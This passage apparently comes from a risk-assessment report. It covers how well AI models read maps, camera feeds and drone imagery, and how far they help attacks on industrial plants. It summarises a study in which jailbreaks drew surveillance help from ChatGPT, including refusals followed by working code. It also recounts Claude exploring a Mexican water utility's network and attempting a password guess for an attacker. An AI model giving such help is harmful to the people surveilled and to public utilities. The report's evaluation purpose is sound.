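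The benchmark contains 2,096 questions about 1,603 maps. About 18% of the maps are for indoor navigation, and 17% show engineering works and facilities. Some questions need a single observation, while 41% require several steps of reasoning. The best of 25 models answered 75% of the questions correctly. For a human comparison, *MapReason-OSM* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, MapEval, on which no model scored above 67% and all of them scored more than 20 points below people.

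That 75% is very weak evidence about satellite images, because topographic maps and images taken from above share one category that makes up only 7% of the collection. An assessor worried about satellite images would do better to commission a small test using harmless sites that someone has surveyed on the ground. Testers could ask both the model and untrained people to count the lorries in a car park or tell a school from a warehouse.

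Online maps already label roads, entrances and public buildings, so a model adds risk mainly when it interprets something no map labels, such as the purpose of a group of unmarked buildings.

### How often a model reads correctly every time

Someone who relies on a model needs it to be right when it matters, and a benchmark average can hide how often it is wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures such failures directly, using 544 questions that are easy for people. More than half include an image. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

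The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues put every question to 18 current models six times, then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on the stricter measure, at 92%.

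People given one attempt at the original questions, without a calculator, got 91% right. The best models therefore beat the average person on a single try, though nobody measured how consistent the people were.

Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistake was misjudging a position, direction or path, which caused 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounting caused another 23%. Models make these same mistakes with floor plans. More reasoning did little to help on visual questions. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its consistency by only 3 percentage points on these questions, compared with 42 on mathematical and rule-following ones.

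Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so models should do better on everyday pictures. Other tests use even harder material. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) sets tasks that require repeated looking, such as counting the separate regions in a tangled figure. GPT-5.5 solved 11% of them, while three people averaged 96%. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. Results range from 11% to 98% depending on the questions and the model, so no single figure describes how well AI can interpret images. An assessor therefore needs the test whose pictures most resemble the floor plans, photographs or maps in question.

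Errors accumulate over a series of readings, as they do over an agent's steps. If mistakes are independent, a model that is 95% accurate on each reading will get ten in a row right about 60% of the time, and a model that is 99% accurate will do so about 90% of the time.

| Readings needed | 90% accuracy each | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 82% | 90% |
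| 30 | 4% | 21% | 55% | 74% |

Raising accuracy per reading from 95% to 99% cuts the failure rate of the ten-step task from 40% to 10%, and more than triples the chance of success on a task with 30 readings. A small gain in benchmark score can therefore make an unreliable model useful for long tasks.

### How much protection the errors give

One view is that anyone planning a crime would be foolish to rely on these answers. Wrong answers often come without a warning. When models failed a question in Kelly and colleagues' exam, their answers included some expression of doubt in 39% of cases for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A novice who can't read a plan would also struggle to notice that the model had misread it.

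The opposing view is that the user can check the answer and try again. This helps less if the model repeats its mistakes. Suppose a task needs ten correct readings, the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and the user notices 80% of the mistakes. If asking again always fixed the mistakes the user noticed, each reading would end up right 99% of the time (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8), and the whole task would succeed about 90% of the time instead of 60%.

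In practice, models often repeat their mistakes. Three more tries at the same question raised the five best models' scores by at most 1.4 percentage points, even though one right answer in four tries was enough to count. At best, the extra tries corrected about two-fifths of the failures. If retries fix only two-fifths of the mistakes the user notices, each reading ends up right 96.6% of the time and the ten-step task succeeds 71% of the time, up from 60% but well short of 90%.

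Checking an answer with a second model is less reliable than it seems, because different models tend to fail on the same pictures. Trying a different picture may be more useful, because when one of the 12 best models had trouble with a family of questions, it usually failed only one of the four variants and got the other three right every time.

The calculation also assumes that every mistake ruins the task, which is often false. In 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Finding seven doors along a corridor instead of six would barely hinder an intruder, but turning left instead of right may waste the minute that the model was supposed to save. Evaluators should therefore give a separate score for mistakes that would change what a person does. Few benchmarks do this, and an overall accuracy figure alone can make a model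 look safer or more dangerous than it is.

An unreliable model may still help someone who would make more mistakes without it. The non-experts who scored 35% at matching buildings would have done much better by copying the answers of a model that scored 84%. Model errors offer the most protection when a task needs many exact readings and one mistake would spoil it, but little when a rough idea of the layout is enough.

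Any protection that models' mistakes offer is shrinking. On the visual questions in Kelly and colleagues' exam, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31% for consistency and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90%. An assessor who counts a model's mistakes as a safeguard should state what the model misreads and retest that with every new version.

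## Testing models on camera feeds, sensor data and drone imagery

Unlike a floor plan, a camera feed changes while a model analyses it. A model monitoring a loading bay has to recognise that the man who walked behind a lorry is the same man who comes out on the other side. It may also have to match him to a figure on another camera, and it has to answer before he leaves. A model can interpret single images well and still fail at these tasks, so evaluators need separate tests for them.

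### What changes when the input is continuous

Models rarely receive every frame of a video. *Thinking with Cameras* (2026), a paper on surveillance footage, samples two frames a second, up to 448 frames and 14,336 visual tokens per clip. Each clip therefore covers less than four minutes, and one that reaches both limits averages 32 tokens per frame, whereas a single large photograph can yield thousands. The model may miss small or brief events as a result, so reports of video tests should state the frame rate and the tokens per frame.

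Delay is the other new problem. If a model takes five seconds to answer, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second has moved 7 metres, and a drone flying at 10 metres a second has moved 50 metres. A simulator can hide this by pausing until the model answers. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a large study of OpenAI's model on robots, includes a prototype test in which the world keeps moving, where GPT-6 Astra's observations could be out of date before it acted on them. Delay matters much less to someone searching last week's recordings, so an assessor should first establish whether the model would be used live.

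### Surveillance video

*Thinking with Cameras* uses two benchmarks. In CCTV-Anomaly, a model classifies and describes the event in a clip. UDVideoQA's questions range from basic understanding to what would have happened if something had been different. The hardest kind counts one and a half times as much as the easiest in the overall score. A security guard mostly needs basic understanding, so the scores for each kind of question are more useful than the overall score.

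The paper also compares a fixed view with one the model can steer. The steerable view suits a site whose cameras can turn and zoom. Someone who has only a recording can see only what the camera captured.

Accuracy on short clips is a poor guide to performance on a real feed, where almost nothing happens. A day of footage contains about 386 clips of the length above. A model that raises a false alarm on 1% of them would produce about four false alarms a day for one camera and 190 for a site with 50 cameras. Guards would soon stop checking them. A useful test therefore includes long stretches of uneventful footage and reports false alarms per camera per day alongside the share of real events caught.

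### Spatial reasoning from drone footage

Objects look small and unfamiliar from above, and two drones may see opposite sides of the same van. *SpatialUAV* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 4,331 questions based on real low-altitude drone images and videos. It excludes any question that either of two language models could answer from the text alone. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 18 models tested, with 56.7 out of 100, while people averaged 89.0.

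| Task | People | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the other drone picture that shows the same scene | 99.5 | 92.6 |
| Find the same object in a second drone's picture | 85.6 | 28.8 |
| Describe how the drone or camera moved during a video | 89.1 | 66.6 |
| Use a drone picture to direct someone on the ground | 96.4 | 45.8 |
| Work out how far the camera turned and moved between two pictures | 40.2 | 8.2 |

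GPT-5.4 could tell that two pictures showed the same place but usually couldn't find the same object in both, so it would be a poor choice for following one vehicle from camera to camera. People answered only a fifth of the questions. On that fifth, GPT-5.4 averaged 50.2 but scored only 4.8 for matching objects, so the scores for individual tasks are less reliable than the averages.

When Zhang and colleagues quadrupled the number of pixels in the images for two of the tasks, the five models they retested improved slightly, stayed level or got worse, so missing detail is evidently only part of the difficulty.

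Newer models are better at combining views. In *RSLiveBench-UAV*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on 35,491 questions about vehicles photographed by drones. They plan to replace a quarter of the scenes with new photographs every month and withhold the answers for at least four months, so that models can't have learned them in training. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 59.9. It scored 69.1 on questions that required combining views, but 38.8 on working out where the camera was and when it took the picture.

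That result came from the model's low reasoning setting. On one task, working out the drone's direction and angle as seen from a car, more reasoning raised its score from 57 to 77, although extra reasoning had barely helped with visual questions in Kelly and colleagues' exam. Evaluators should therefore try the highest setting on spatial tasks before concluding that a model can't do them.

Height and camera angle also affected scores. GPT-6 Astra scored about 16 points lower from the greatest heights than from the lowest, and 12 points lower looking straight down than at a shallow angle. None of the AI models did well at naming a vehicle's make and model from the air. The best scored below 27, even with answers pooled from several pictures of each vehicle.

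These questions all use still images. *AeroGround* (2026) tests whether models can combine a drone's view with one from the street. People scored 93.3 on it, and guessing would score 24.6. A small model trained for spatial reasoning scored only 33.8, so a specialised model will not necessarily be good at this.

### Following instructions in flight

Tests of language-guided drones come in two main kinds. In one, the drone carries out a short manoeuvre, such as circling a car. In the other, it has to search for something or follow a long route.

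Short manoeuvres are close to solved in simulation. In *UAV-Flow++*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a specialised model on more than 40,000 flights, about three-quarters of them real-world flights by expert pilots. The model receives a flight instruction, the camera's view and the drone's position and orientation. After learning to imitate the pilots, it succeeded in 76% of 273 simulated test flights. Practice with automatic feedback raised that to 93%.

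The same team also flew real drones indoors and outdoors. The model ran on a computer on the ground, and the system chose points further along the flight path to allow for the delay. This is a practical way to handle out-of-date images. The 93% score, however, comes from simulations with short, clear commands.

General models do less well when they have to fly the drone themselves. *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026) found that agents built on them flew unstably, and that they succeeded less often and took longer than a system with a dedicated flight planner, which accounts for how the drone moves and what it might hit.

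The strongest results for general models come from simulated walks through buildings. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, gave GPT-6 Astra one camera and written directions. At the highest reasoning setting, it reached the goal in 81% of 100 episodes, 9 percentage points above the best specially trained system. The trained systems, however, were tested on a larger set of episodes. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026) tested the same model on 50 episodes of the same benchmark with a depth sensor added, and it succeeded in 52%.

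The 29-point gap is too large for the small samples alone to explain. The two teams gave the model different sensors, memory and ways of moving, and those choices can affect the results as much as the model does. An assessor who reads that a model "can navigate" needs to know what equipment and software it was tested with.

Success rates also leave out wasted distance, which a drone pays for in battery life. A common measure corrects for this:

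path-weighted success = average of [success × (shortest route / route taken)]

Each episode's score is its success (1 or 0) multiplied by the length of the shortest possible route as a fraction of the route taken. That fraction can't exceed 1, so the average score can't exceed the success rate. In the 50-episode test, the average score was 48.9% and the success rate was 52%, which means that in successful episodes the shortest route was on average about 94% of the length of the route taken. In another 10% of episodes, the model passed the goal but failed to finish there. Searching is less efficient than following directions. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the model found the requested object 82% of the time but took substantial detours.

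### A language model at the controls of a humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is the widest current test of general models as robot controllers, though it uses a simulated humanoid rather than a flying robot. Each model controlled a body with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head, on ten household and light industrial tasks. The model got five practice episodes per task, could keep the notes and code it wrote, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

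GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Success varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor, which accounted for 30 of its 61 successes. On the other seven tasks it succeeded 44% of the time. Across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

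The 61% figure is a poor estimate of how often the model could fly a drone, because most of the failures that Artificial Analysis describes involved handling objects, which a camera drone doesn't have to do. The task closest to a drone's work was walking to a goal without disturbing a package, and every model succeeded at that in every episode. Many drones can also hover unaided while a model computes its next action.

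On the other hand, the test didn't include wind, loss of radio signal or a flat battery, and a drone that hits a wall may not be able to try again. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that the model couldn't reliably recover from irreversible mistakes. In simulation, allowing the model up to ten times as many steps greatly improved its results on some tasks. On real robots, safety rules and mechanical limits made it much harder to improve results by adding steps.

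The test does show that a general model can learn to control an unfamiliar machine with very little practice. How much of the control the model must handle itself depends on the machine. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that models mostly failed when driving a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when supervising a controller trained for the job. A drone's autopilot is such a controller, so evaluators should test a model together with the flight software a user could realistically obtain. They should test separately whether the model refuses dangerous instructions.

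### ChatGPT as a surveillance assistant

Someone who wants to watch other people may need more help designing a surveillance system than interpreting its images. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) sent 110 written requests to ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026, without logging in. The requests covered seven areas, including camera networks, tracking individuals, surveillance code and automated monitoring. Half were plain requests, and half were jailbreaks, which are worded to get past a model's safeguards, for instance by presenting the task as fiction.

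Hussain read every response and recorded whether it gave substantive help, whether it mentioned law or ethics, whether it suggested a more private alternative, and whether it combined a refusal with harmful material. Two other AI models judged the same responses as a check, and their judgments of whether ChatGPT had helped matched Hussain's for 85% to 96% of the responses.

ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks, for a total of 73 out of 110. It was most helpful with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, assisting with 11 of 12. Hussain takes this as a sign that the model fails to detect the risk of combining capabilities that seem harmless alone.

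ChatGPT sometimes refused a request and then helped with it anyway. When asked about suppressing protests, it declined to give instructions for identifying dissidents, then described how a government's systems would do it. In three of the 110 responses, it refused but still supplied working code for a narrower version of the task. It did so a fourth time when Hussain repeated a failed request with a jailbreak added. Two standard automatic classifiers gave all four responses low harm scores. Evaluators who only count refusals will therefore miss some of the help a model gives, so they also need to judge the rest of each response.

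The overall rate of 66% shouldn't be read as ChatGPT's failure rate, because Hussain developed the requests by trial and error to draw out a range of responses, ran most of them only once, and was the only human judge. Some requests, such as designing a camera network or monitoring delivery drivers for fatigue, also have ordinary uses. The study had no comparison group using a search engine, so it provides evidence of capability but doesn't measure uplift. Hussain argues that ChatGPT adds risk because it assembles scattered information and answers follow-up questions, which would help an amateur more than a surveillance engineer.

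### Hacked cameras in war

Armed forces have already used hacked cameras to help aim weapons. In January 2024 Ukraine's security service said Russian intelligence had hacked two cameras in Kyiv and used them to observe air defences and possible targets during a missile attack. In November 2025 Amazon's threat intelligence team reported that a hacking group linked to Iran's intelligence ministry had gained access to live camera feeds from Jerusalem that June, six days before Iran fired missiles at the city. Israeli officials said Iran was using hacked cameras to correct its aim.

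Amazon also described an Iranian group that broke into a ship's cameras in 2022. In January 2024 the group used ship-tracking data, rather than pictures, to look up the position of a particular vessel. Houthi forces fired at that vessel days later without success.

Neither the Ukrainian account nor Amazon's mentions a vision-language model. A person can see from a live picture where a missile landed, so the valuable step was getting into the camera. These cases belong in the baseline, as evidence of what attackers could do without a model. A model might help by sorting through thousands of feeds that nobody has time to watch, but these cases don't show that anyone has used one that way.

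Language models have come closer to military targeting through text. Hussain cites reporting that the Pentagon's Maven system included a language model for searching and summarising intelligence reports. The reporting concerned a US strike on a school in Iran in February 2026, and how much the model was used in that strike remains unclear.

### What a model adds to detectors and guards

Software was picking out objects in drone footage long before multimodal models arrived. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to speed up that work, and police already had number-plate readers and face recognition. Such programs are fast enough and use little enough computing power to run on every frame, but many find only what their developers trained them to find. A vision-language model can check whether an image matches a description it wasn't trained on, such as "a woman in a green coat with a walking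 frame".

In the drone system that Ryu, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Alt-UAV*, one program builds a three-dimensional map, another finds objects that might match a description, and geometric calculations then determine where to fly. The vision-language model mainly judges whether the object is the right one. Ryu and colleagues don't let it choose heights or movements because its spatial reasoning is too weak. If an attacker used a similar system, much of its capability would come from parts that a safeguard on the vision-language model doesn't affect.

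The same division of work suits **search and rescue**. If a detector flags 40 shapes on a hillside and one is a missing walker, a model that correctly dismisses 90% of the other 39 leaves about five places to check. But if it also dismisses the walker one time in ten, rescuers may fly past them. *Alt-UAV* reduces that danger by flying closer whenever the model's answer from a distance is "yes" or "unclear", and landing only after a close-up picture confirms the match. Rescuers can tolerate many false alarms, so a test for this use should give the most weight to missed people.

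For **perimeter monitoring**, a model could save the time that guards spend checking whether an alarm is real. In the archive example, guards who responded a minute sooner raised effectiveness from 0.40 back to 0.72 against an intruder who knew the layout. A model that took a minute off alarm checking would have the same effect if it made no mistakes. If it wrongly dismissed 10% of real alarms at each detection point, the chances of detection would fall from 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.45 and 0.72:

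effectiveness = (1 − 0.55 × 0.28) × 0.8 ≈ 0.68

The archive would still be much better protected than at 0.40. But if the guards already responded in four minutes, the model would save no time that mattered, and its mistakes would make the site slightly less safe.

**Infrastructure inspection** is easier. A bridge doesn't move, so delay hardly matters, and the operator can photograph a doubtful spot again. Combining several views can help a good deal. GPT-6 Astra's recognition score rose by 12 points when Zhou and colleagues pooled its answers from different views of each vehicle. An inspector with the owner's permission can also fly a drone low and close, where models are most accurate, while a stranger who has to keep their distance gets worse pictures.

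Inspectors can't yet rely on a model alone to spot abnormal or dangerous areas in drone pictures. On the part of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark that tests this, people scored 100 and the best models scored 76.5. Inspectors can still use a model to choose which photographs an engineer looks at first, as long as the engineer looks at the others too.

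## Judging the risk to industrial plants and utilities

Someone who breaks into a water company's network may copy hundreds of drawings and readings from equipment they have never seen, but they usually have no engineer to tell them what would happen if they changed a setting. This helps explain why many attackers get into industrial networks but few do serious damage there. To judge the risk from AI, an assessor has to work out how much of this missing understanding a model could supply.

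### Why getting into the network isn't enough

Some commercial greenhouses use computers to run the vents, heating and watering. An intruder who wanted to ruin the tomatoes in one would have to know several things.

| What the intruder must know | In the greenhouse | Where people usually learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Which computers control equipment | Which machine runs the heating | General IT work |
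| How to send a command | How to change the temperature setting | Manuals for the controller |
| What the command would do | How cold the plants can get before they die | Years of growing tomatoes |
| How the site would respond | Whether a backup heater starts, and who gets an alarm | The site's own drawings and staff |

The last two rows cover process knowledge, which is hard to acquire from outside because plants that make the same product can be built quite differently. Many plants also have protections that no network command can switch off, such as mechanical relief valves, and staff who can take manual control.

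Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of entering a plant's office network, and then a 40% chance of reaching the controllers. Once there, they have a 5% chance of knowing what change would cause damage, and the plant's protections fail to prevent it half the time:

chance of damage = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5%

| Help from a model | Chance of damage |
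|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| Both network steps always succeed | 2.5% |
| Process knowledge rises from 5% to 50% | 5% |
| Both | 25% |

Help with process knowledge makes the bigger difference because that step had the most room for improvement. It also multiplies the effect of help with breaking into networks. As models get better at breaking in, attackers' ignorance of the plant prevents a larger share of the damage, so it becomes more important to know whether a model can teach them what they lack.

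### Two attacks on Israeli industry

The security company Kaspersky listed about forty attacks on industrial organisations in its review of the second quarter of 2026. Most involved familiar methods such as phishing and ransomware, and only a few reached the machinery. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* sorts those few attacks by how well the attacker understood the equipment.

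An intruder at an Israeli food producer destroyed a refrigeration system's compressors by changing its settings, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Sending commands to an industrial controller has been easy for years, but this intruder also knew enough about refrigeration to choose commands that would destroy the compressors.

ZionSiphon, a piece of malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, did no damage. The security company Darktrace found that a programming error made it delete itself before it could act. The part meant to interfere with the water was also unfinished.

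Knowledge of the machinery explains only part of the difference between these two outcomes, though Help Net Security treats it as the whole explanation. ZionSiphon's creators seem to have had some idea of which changes at a water plant would be dangerous, and Darktrace thought a working version could have done real damage. Much of what the creators lacked was skill at writing working software, and current models are very good at that. An assessor who treats ZionSiphon purely as a failure of process knowledge could therefore underestimate how much a model would have helped.

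The sabotage program fast16, which dates from 2005 and which the research group SentinelLabs uncovered, is at the other extreme. It quietly corrupted the results of engineering simulations without touching any machinery, and did this so selectively that its creators must have understood nuclear weapon design. Very few attackers have specialists with that knowledge, and those who do have little need for a chatbot's help.

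Attackers can also disrupt a process without understanding it. In a separate case, the group behind the food plant attack wiped a controller's configuration. Stopping a process takes much less knowledge than making it destroy its own equipment, so an assessor should estimate the chances of a stoppage, damaged equipment and injury separately. A model might make a week-long water outage more likely without raising the risk of an explosion.

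### How rare physical effects are

Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells industrial security products, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. An assessor should check what such a count includes before using it as a baseline. If a factory stops work because ransomware has locked its office computers, the effect is physical, but the attacker didn't need to know how the plant's processes work.

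Lack of knowledge is one explanation for the small number. Another comes from Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who told TechTarget that organised criminals want money and that hurting people is bad for business, while states have to worry about retaliation. If Harrington is right, many capable groups could do more damage than they choose to, and a model that explained refrigeration to them would change little.

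The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If lack of knowledge is the main obstacle, attacks should become more common as models improve. If lack of motive is the main obstacle, the increase should come mostly from people who already want to do damage but have lacked the means. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at Gartner, another research firm, worries about these people because AI can now take in technical drawings and process manuals from public sources, so activists or "anyone determined enough" could learn how a plant's controls work.

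Internet traffic is consistent with either explanation. Between September and November 2025, Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read values from industrial equipment, sent to 14,426 addresses in 70 countries. But all the attempts to change a value came from a single machine.

There are signs that more groups are preparing to attack plants and utilities. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, reported in 2026 that several groups were mapping control loops. A control loop is a sensor, a controller and a device such as a valve that together hold something steady, like the level in a tank. The groups had copied configuration files and alarm data from engineers' computers. Attackers can therefore steal information about how a plant's process works, but they still have to make sense of the files, and a model might shorten that work considerably.

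### Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial attack

A cyber range is a simulated network on which evaluators test attack and defence skills. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has one with an industrial part called Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Results on it changed quickly during 2026.

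| Date | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to February | The most recent models tested | Averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Did not finish |
| May | A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |

The April failure is weak evidence of how well the model can attack industrial systems. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the IT sections of the range, so the testers couldn't conclude that it was bad at attacking operational technology. The test hardly addressed whether plants were safe from AI, though anyone who read only the headline result in April might have thought they were fairly safe.

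The May result came from a newer version of the same model, which the institute received after its first round of tests. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that large jumps in capability don't always require a new model release. An assessment should therefore record exactly which version was tested and when. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, tested around the same time, could not solve Cooling Tower, according to R&D World.

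With only three successes in ten attempts, the model's true success rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a 30% rate would be high if an attacker could keep trying, because five independent attempts would produce at least one success 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). At a real plant, though, the first failure might alert the staff or lock an account, which would make later attempts less likely to work.

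The conditions also favoured the model. The AI Security Institute describes its ranges at the time as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already had initial access. The tests did not penalise models for actions that would have set off security alerts. However, the institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and it expected a higher limit to improve the results.

Finishing the range shows that a model can take an attack from the IT side to a simulated control system. It is weaker evidence that the model understands the industrial process. A seven-step range can include few of the surprises of a real plant, and the result doesn't show whether the model could predict how a change would affect unfamiliar equipment. A more informative range would connect the controllers to a physical simulation, so that a badly chosen command had no effect or tripped a safety device. Researchers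 have the means to build one. For instance, Anthropic and the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have rehearsed an attack on a simulated water plant to help defenders.

A range can also test whether a model does its work without breaking anything. Ho's *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing* describes a pilot benchmark that includes a simulated water-treatment control system. It rewards a model for finding security weaknesses while keeping the system available. A utility needs both from an authorised tester, who must not stop the pumps. Someone trying to cause an outage doesn't need to keep the system available, so a model could score poorly on this benchmark and still be dangerous.

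### Zero Energy, a harder test without a plant

In December 2026 the institute published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. It simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Despite its name, the range therefore tests breaking into networks and includes no plant to damage.

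Earlier ranges contained a weak route that the designers had planted for models to find. Zero Energy has none, as the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, and its security controls are stronger. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Attempts solved | Median time | Median cost |
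|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models devised experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's decision to place both models at "Critical", the top level of the company's cyber risk scale.

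Three conditions limit what the result says about attacks on real organisations:

- **Safeguards were off.** The testers disabled the protections that OpenAI applies to the public versions, so the result shows what the models can do, and not what an ordinary user can get from them.
- **Nobody was defending.** The range had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders and responding.
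- **The models had a head start.** A configuration mistake gave them more access to internal systems than the designers intended. They had no login details, but in effect they began as intruders who already had a foothold.

For a utility, the head start that tests give the model may matter least, because thieves and careless suppliers regularly provide footholds. The lack of defenders in the tests matters more, which is why RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that cyber tests include active defenders. In the security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. An attack on a plant with good monitoring would therefore depend on the model's weaker skill.

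Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, although the model solved Zero Energy, which was built to resist attack. Both findings can be right because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Anyone relying on the word should find out which defences the target had and whether people were operating them.

Zero Energy changes how an assessor should interpret Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower in April. The model failed because it couldn't get past the IT sections, but models have since become so much better at that kind of work that a plant's owner shouldn't count on the office network to stop them. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about what happens after a model reaches the controllers.

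### What happened in Monterrey

The January 2026 intrusion at a Mexican water utility is the best-documented case of a model helping an attacker find industrial equipment. The utility, which serves the Monterrey metropolitan area, was one of several Mexican public bodies that an unknown attacker broke into between December 2025 and February 2026. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials and asked Dragos to examine those that concerned the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes what the company learned from more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

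The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the data they collected. Once inside the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that passed data between the office network and the industrial side, identified it as a gateway to important equipment, and researched how to get in. It then ran an automated attempt to guess the password, which failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had breached the industrial side.

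The attacker had shown no meaningful knowledge of operational technology and no prior interest in it. On this evidence, an AI model can make a data thief a possible threat to a water supply just by pointing out what else is on the network. A threat model that includes only people who set out to attack a plant will not cover this kind of attacker.

Nothing in Dragos's account shows Claude working out what a change to the pumps would do to the city's water, and the attack stopped before anyone could find out whether it could. Help Net Security argues that a model that can recognise a gateway and explain its importance supplies the knowledge whose scarcity has kept such attacks rare. But the scarce knowledge was thought to be process knowledge, and recognising a gateway is only the first row of the greenhouse table.

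Dragos is more cautious, concluding that current models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities" (ICS stands for industrial control systems). Most of the techniques in the scripts were already public. In Dragos's view, AI mattered because it made industrial equipment more visible to attackers and did in hours what had taken days or weeks.

A lack of new capabilities is only partly reassuring, because working faster helps an intruder avoid discovery. Suppose a utility's staff have a 3% chance of noticing an intruder on any given day. An intruder who needs 60 days to study the network has about a 16% chance of staying hidden throughout (0.97^60). One with the same knowledge who needs only 5 days has an 86% chance, which is over five times as high.

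Working fast can also make an intruder easier to detect. Thousands of password guesses are much easier to spot than a person quietly reading files. If hurrying raised the daily chance of discovery to 20%, the five-day intruder would have only a 33% chance of staying hidden. That is still twice the slow intruder's chance, but the advantage is much smaller. The utility therefore benefits from monitoring that detects sudden bursts of activity.

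Dragos sells industrial monitoring, so its advice that prevention alone is no longer sufficient also suits its business. Its finding that models added no new industrial capability is more persuasive because the company could profit from alarm. The finding still rests on one attacker and on models from the turn of the year. Dragos reported what happened in that intrusion and in others it had seen, but did not test what the models could have done for a more capable user.

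### The August 2026 warning about controllers

On 19 August 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI to write tools aimed at programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and similar equipment. Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* that the AI-written scripts were disguised as legitimate monitoring software. The agencies called this "an active threat" and said AI was greatly reducing the expertise and time needed to develop such tools.

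In Monterrey, a model found an entry point to the industrial side. The attackers in the warning went further by using AI to write software for the controllers themselves, which corresponds to the second row of the greenhouse table. But the agencies described the activity as reconnaissance and preparation, probably for later attacks, and did not report that the scripts had damaged anything.

*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the scripts targeted a type of device that had played a key role in attacks on American water utilities in the same month as the warning. A link is therefore plausible, but this doesn't establish that AI-written code caused any of the boil-water notices. Sabin also reports that the disruption had been limited so far.

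Security specialists disagree about how much protection is left. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, told Greig that time had replaced expertise as the barrier. Proctor called the activity the first half of an operation and said "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". If he is right, process knowledge offers much less protection than the food plant and ZionSiphon cases suggest.

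Proctor is probably right about stoppages. An attacker who controls a pump can switch it off without knowing much about water. Destroying equipment or poisoning a supply without anyone noticing takes more knowledge, because the attacker must predict how the process, its protections and its operators will react. People disagree partly because they have different outcomes in mind, which is another reason to estimate the risk of each outcome separately.

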